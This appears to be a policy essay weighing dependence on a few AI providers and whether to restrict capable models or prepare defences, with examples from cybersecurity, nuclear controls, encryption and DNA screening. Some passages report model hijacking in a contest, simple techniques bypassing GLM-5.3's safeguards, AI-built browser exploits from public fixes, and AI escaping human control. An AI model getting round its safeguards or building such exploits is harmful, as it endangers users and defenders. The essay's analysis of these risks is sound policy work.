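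The designation applied to one company, so agencies and contractors could turn to its competitors. Foreign customers face a larger shared risk because the three leading providers are all American. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to disable two models for everyone also applied to only one company, but a similar order could cover several. A hospital in Canada could switch between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google if one provider's servers failed, but it might lose access to all three if Washington restricted foreign access.

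Companies can cut users off for ordinary commercial reasons too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that when a developer retires a popular model, the risks that many businesses face can change at the same time. Each business has to test the replacement on its own work, because a model that is better on average may still be worse at a particular task.

### Are large providers safer?

Defenders of concentration usually argue that a large provider can afford better engineers, more spare equipment and stronger security than a small one. Suppose a large provider is unavailable 0.1 percent of the time and each small one 1 percent of the time. If 1,000 hospitals use the large provider, each loses about 9 hours of service a year, or about 8,800 hospital-hours in total. If each uses a different small provider, the total is about 88,000.

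By that measure, concentration is ten times better. But when the large provider fails, all 1,000 hospitals lose AI at once, whereas failures among the small providers leave about 10 hospitals without it at any given moment. Those 10 can send patients to other hospitals, which isn't possible when all 1,000 are affected. Concentration is worse in this example only if an hour without AI does more than ten times as much harm per hospital when every hospital is affected. That is plausible for emergency care or payments but unlikely for drafting letters.

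Amazon's record partly supports the defence. The Virginia outage lasted less than 0.2 percent of a year, and many hospitals could not run their own servers as reliably. But size doesn't guarantee security against every threat. Engineering skill would not have stopped the drones. Google is one of the largest AI companies, yet its Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest model to hijack in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran.

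Local copies of open-weight models protect users well against outages and orders but do little about shared flaws. A thousand organisations that run the same version of Qwen share its flaws, and so do many of the models built from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that even separately developed models may share vulnerabilities, because they seem to process information in similar ways. Attackers can also study published weights for as long as they like.

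### Ways to reduce dependence

The cheapest protection for most organisations is a second provider, if they test it. Prompts and software that work with one model often need changes for another, so staff have to maintain and check two versions. The second provider should also use different data centres. Buying the same model through a cloud company doesn't count as a backup. In June 2026, Amazon's cloud customers lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 too, because Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

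If one provider fails, the others may not have room for all its customers. If three companies shared the market equally, each of the remaining two would need to handle 50 percent more work. Chips are too scarce for companies to leave that many idle, so the remaining providers would probably serve their existing customers first. A customer can reserve backup capacity, but it has to pay for that capacity even if it never uses it.

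Organisations can instead keep an open-weight model on their own computers, which would keep working during an outage, a chip shortage or a political dispute. But the organisation has to buy hardware, hire people to run it and install its own updates, and the model will usually be some months behind the best closed ones. A hospital could limit the cost by using a small local model only for essential tasks, such as summarising patient records, and going without AI for other tasks until its main provider returned. If the model is Chinese, the hospital also has to consider that its own government might ban it.

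Countries that lack a leading AI company could also build a model together. Ten countries would each have to pay nearly $4 billion a year to match Anthropic's recent spending on compute, which was nearly $10 billion a quarter. They could save a great deal by accepting a model that lags behind the best. If training costs fall eightfold a year, a model as good as today's best would cost about an eighth as much to train a year from now, although the countries would still have to pay to run it for their citizens.

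Such a project would protect its members from an American or Chinese decision to withdraw a model. It would not protect them from a chip shortage or from any limits Washington could put on chip sales, since they would still depend on Nvidia and TSMC. The members would also depend on one another. They would have to agree in advance on who controls the weights, who gets computing time when it is scarce, and whether a country that leaves can keep a copy. Giving every member a copy would make the project hard for any one government to shut down, but would give thieves more places to steal the model from.

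## Blocking access compared with preparing for it

A backup provider can keep a hospital's own AI working, but it can't stop a criminal from using AI against the hospital. A government can try to keep capable models away from attackers, or it can prepare for attackers to have them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides that preparation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. In the hospital's case, this could mean prosecuting hacking gangs, repairing the hospital's software and keeping offline copies of its records. Governments can do both, but they have limited money and political attention, so they have to decide which comes first.

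### The case for resilience

In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restriction can delay access by a few months at most, because capable models soon become available as open weights or hosted services. Their claim roughly fits the measured lags in cyber ability, which were four to seven months in AISI's July tests and six to seven in Epoch AI's October estimate.

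A government would need more and more power to hold a capability back for longer. It would have to restrict open-weight models and hosted access, then perhaps license each new model and limit where researchers may work. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restriction to specify where they would stop. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm and bypasses normal lawmaking. The order of June 12, 2026 against Anthropic's models did all three. But escalation isn't inevitable. The Commerce Department lifted that order after 18 days, and the United States has not banned open-weight models.

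They also worry that a single breakthrough in cheap training could defeat a defence that relies on keeping models scarce. Cheap training would weaken most of a government's controls on chips, weights and accounts at once, because more developers could build a dangerous model and any of them could publish it. Repaired software and offline backups would still protect a hospital, regardless of how the attacker got the model.

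Kapoor and Narayanan also point to the record in cybersecurity. Companies responded to internet worms by paying people to report flaws, building safer browsers and operating systems, and testing software automatically. Governments didn't restrict computers in response. Some of the testing tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years, and anyone could download them. They helped defenders more than attackers because defenders had better access to their own systems. The transition was still painful, and for a while 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline.

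This precedent is only partly reassuring. Older tools could find flaws, but turning a flaw into a working attack usually took a skilled person. Language models can now do much of that work too.

### The case for blocking access

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous models from terrorists and other malicious actors indefinitely. They would track advanced chips much as governments track enriched uranium, protect model weights from theft, and build safeguards into the models. They would also rule out publishing the weights of a model with an expert virologist's skills.

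Their main reason is that some attacks take far fewer resources than the defence against them. A pathogen can spread from one release, whereas the defence may have to reach billions of people. Covid-19 vaccines were developed at record speed, yet the first American authorisation came about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. That is longer than any recent estimate of the average capability lag. Power and water systems have a similar problem, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "patch lag". Their operators may take a long time to install a fix because they run old equipment and can't easily shut it down.

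AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* questions whether ordinary defences will keep working. The group expects AI to improve itself rapidly within about a decade. It argues that email filters and staff training are reasonable protection against a common fraudster, but that a much more capable opponent would be more like a foreign intelligence agency targeting you. Early controls would therefore be valuable because they give people time to find better ones. However, the essay is mostly about hostile AI systems, which are a different problem from a criminal with a somewhat better hacking tool.

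AI Futures Project also objects to waiting for proof of danger. In early March 2020, some commentators saw Covid-19 spreading exponentially and expected a pandemic, while others thought extreme outcomes were rare and the forecast relied on too many assumptions. Waiting to be sure would have wasted the time when preparation was most useful. This is a good argument for acting early, but it supports preparations such as stockpiling masks as much as it supports restricting access to models.

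### What nuclear weapons and encryption suggest

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the type that sustains the explosion, and weapons programmes usually raise that share to around 90 percent, which takes a specialised plant. Inspectors can visit the plant and account for the material. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Controls on material are part of the reason, and so are alliances, because a country under American protection has less need for its own bomb.

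Toner imagines what would have happened if bombs had needed less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could have monitored a few large facilities, but eventually they would have had to monitor anyone with a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The computing needed for a given AI ability is shrinking in the same way.

Encryption was much harder to contain because it consisted of knowledge and code. For much of the 1990s, American companies could generally export only software with weak keys, often 40 bits long. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so

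2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion

In 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley used a network of computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values. Software with stronger encryption was already circulating abroad. Federal investigators investigated Phil Zimmermann for three years after his encryption program PGP spread over the internet, but never charged him. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with encryption code. After court challenges and pressure from industry, the government dropped most of the export limits in January 2000.

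The limits were intended to keep strong encryption from foreigners, but they also weakened the security of ordinary users, including Americans. In 2015, 15 years after the limits were repealed, researchers found that many web servers still accepted the old export-grade encryption and that an attacker could trick browsers into using it.

AI shares some features with each.

| Part of AI | Like nuclear material | Like encryption |
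|---|---|---|
| Chips | Physical, scarce and made by a few companies | Useful to ordinary businesses everywhere |
| Model weights | Very expensive to produce at the frontier | Anyone can copy a published file |
| Training methods | Partly depend on experts' practical experience | Spread through papers, code and conversation |
| Hosted access | The supplier can vet users and cut them off | Has a huge number of harmless users |

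The nuclear comparison therefore supports limits on who can train the most advanced models. Once someone has published a model's weights, encryption is the better comparison, and the failure of the encryption controls shows that AI controls may fail too. Encryption mainly protects its users, so its spread made most people safer, but the spread of a model that can design attacks could be harmful.

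### Delay as time to prepare

Toner accepts that AI could soon help people carry out attacks that kill thousands or millions. But Toner thinks indefinite nonproliferation would be ineffective and would damage freedom. Toner would instead use limited delays to prepare. Preparation could include helping power companies rework their security, planning for recovery from a major cyberattack, stockpiling protective equipment and building capacity to expand vaccine production quickly.

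Besides delaying the spread of a capability, a government can lengthen the adaptation window by predicting the capability earlier. A simple formula shows how these fit together:

exposed time = R − (F + L + D)

*R* is the time needed to build a defence, *F* is the warning before the capability first appears, *L* is the lag before attackers get it, and *D* is the delay a control adds. The defence is ready in time if *R* is no more than *F* + *L* + *D*.

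Suppose the lag is six months and nobody had any warning. If a defence takes eight months, people are exposed for two months, and a control that adds three months to the lag closes that gap. If the defence takes five years, the same control only shortens the exposure from 54 months to 51. Delay is most valuable when defenders can nearly finish in time. Six months of warning would give defenders twice as much extra time as the three-month delay, without restricting anyone, if they started work immediately.

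Some people who call for nonproliferation have told Toner in private that they really want a delay of a year or two, which is close to Toner's own position. But Toner warns that there may be too little time to prepare, especially if several new threats arrive together. A new technique might also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving defenders no time to prepare. And Toner doesn't expect adaptation to work as well against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

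### Whether defenders use the time

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, made heavy use of its early access to Mythos Preview. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to more capable models and to better ways of directing them and filtering out false reports, so early access alone doesn't explain it. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively."

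This head start was short. In September, Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that attackers could now get an open-weight model with similarly strong abilities. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of Anthropic's simulated tests.

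Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that its developer, Z.ai, created a small adaptation window by delaying the release of the weights by two weeks and giving selected security partners access first. Two weeks is enough time to repair some urgent flaws, but not nearly enough to replace a water company's old equipment.

A published security fix can also help attackers. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so anyone can read a fix before users receive it, a period security experts call the patch gap. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap. They gave the model only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. For all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, the model built a web page that could read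 a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

The low price excludes the work that made the attacks possible. The team spent more than $100,000 in total on its Firefox research, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. Its attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on October 27 after the team reported it. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed despite about $100,000 of computing. The results show that an open-weight model can exploit the patch gap, but not that every browser is equally vulnerable.

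Keeping a program's source code private offers limited protection. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, and the model produced eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

Faster updates would shrink the patch gap. Suppose a fix can become public at any point in a release cycle of *T* days, users get it in the next release, and an attacker needs *e* days to exploit it. The average time users are exposed is

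(T − e)² / 2T

If the attacker needs two days, this comes to about 12 days for a four-week cycle and 1.8 days for a weekly one. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Ament and colleagues suggest going further by keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. People who put off installing updates remain exposed longer, whatever the release schedule.

Website owners also have to install repairs, and some can do so much faster than others. An estimated 70 percent of websites run on the programming language PHP. If its maintainers published an urgent repair, a large organisation could install it within hours or limit access to its site in the meantime. A small business whose website nobody maintains might have neither the staff to install it overnight nor an easy way to operate without the site. More months of restricted access to AI would help such a business only if someone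 used them to set up automatic updates or move the website to a host that installs them.

### Screening synthetic DNA

Companies make DNA to order for laboratories, and someone trying to build a dangerous virus might order parts of it this way. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones, and checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want any that match. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as a model for AI safeguards, in which ordinary users would have normal access and a few risky requests would require proof of identity and purpose. Toner also supports DNA screening, as do Kapoor and Narayanan, because it works whether or not the customer had help from AI.

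Screening is far from complete. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen, has estimated that its members represent about 80 percent of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. An attacker can choose a company that doesn't screen, so this figure doesn't measure the share of attackers that screening would stop. Some laboratories also have machines that make short pieces of DNA in-house.

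Even companies that screen orders can miss dangerous ones. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The fragments were harmless on their own, and assembling a working virus takes further skill, so the test measured a weakness in one barrier, not how easy a whole attack would be. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. The team used the adaptation window well by working with suppliers to update the software, and the updated version caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. However, nobody made the toxins to check which designs would have worked.

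American policy is a less encouraging example. A 2024 framework, which followed from President Biden's executive order on AI, required federally funded researchers to buy DNA from companies that screen orders, but it didn't cover private buyers. In April 2025 Toner judged that the adaptation window had already opened for models that help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's warning that its models were close to that ability. In May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline, even though DNA screening has support from people who disagree about almost everything else in AI policy.

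DNA screening also combines the two approaches. It makes society more resilient to a misused AI model by restricting access to synthetic DNA, which an attacker also needs. Such a restriction can last longer than a restriction on AI models if the other input stays scarce and can't be copied like a file.

### Why governments prepare too little

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that preparation is harder because so many people have to cooperate. Congress must provide money, agencies must work together, and hospitals, schools and local governments must change how they operate. The American system gives many of them a chance to delay or block action. A president can restrict an AI company much more easily, as the June order showed. Restrictions can also be "morally satisfying" because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk.

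The costs and benefits of preparation often fall on different people, too. Suppose $300,000 of security work would prevent a 1 percent chance of an attack that costs a hospital $10 million and its patients, insurers and neighbouring hospitals another $30 million. The work is worth $100,000 to the hospital and $400,000 to everyone together. The hospital would lose money by paying for it, so it may not do the work without a subsidy or a legal requirement. Politicians also have less reason to fund preparation because voters rarely notice when an attack is prevented.

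*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for RAND, offers governments a more self-interested reason to prepare. Jackson expects regular losses from AI accidents and misuse, so a country that adopts AI later but manages the risks better could end up ahead. For example, a country that gains $80 billion from AI and loses $10 billion to such incidents does better than one that gains $100 billion and loses $40 billion. This argument may persuade officials who think of AI policy mainly as a race with China, although nobody has good estimates of the gains or the losses.

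### Measures both sides accept

Supporters of the two approaches agree on some measures. Kapoor, Narayanan and Toner favor resilience, but none of them is asking developers to publish every model immediately. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency requirements, outside audits and legal protection for safety researchers as areas of agreement, but note that little concrete federal action has followed. They also accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time, and they call chip export controls a modest intervention on which reasonable people can disagree. Toner is open to chip tracking, protected weights and model safeguards as parts of a wider strategy.

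The main disagreement is about what should happen when defenders' head start ends. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 gave defenders a short head start and then made the weights public. For a model with an expert virologist's skills, Toner might want a much longer delay and an urgent effort to improve DNA screening and vaccine production before others caught up. Hendrycks and colleagues would never publish such a model's weights, and would need every other capable developer to do the same.
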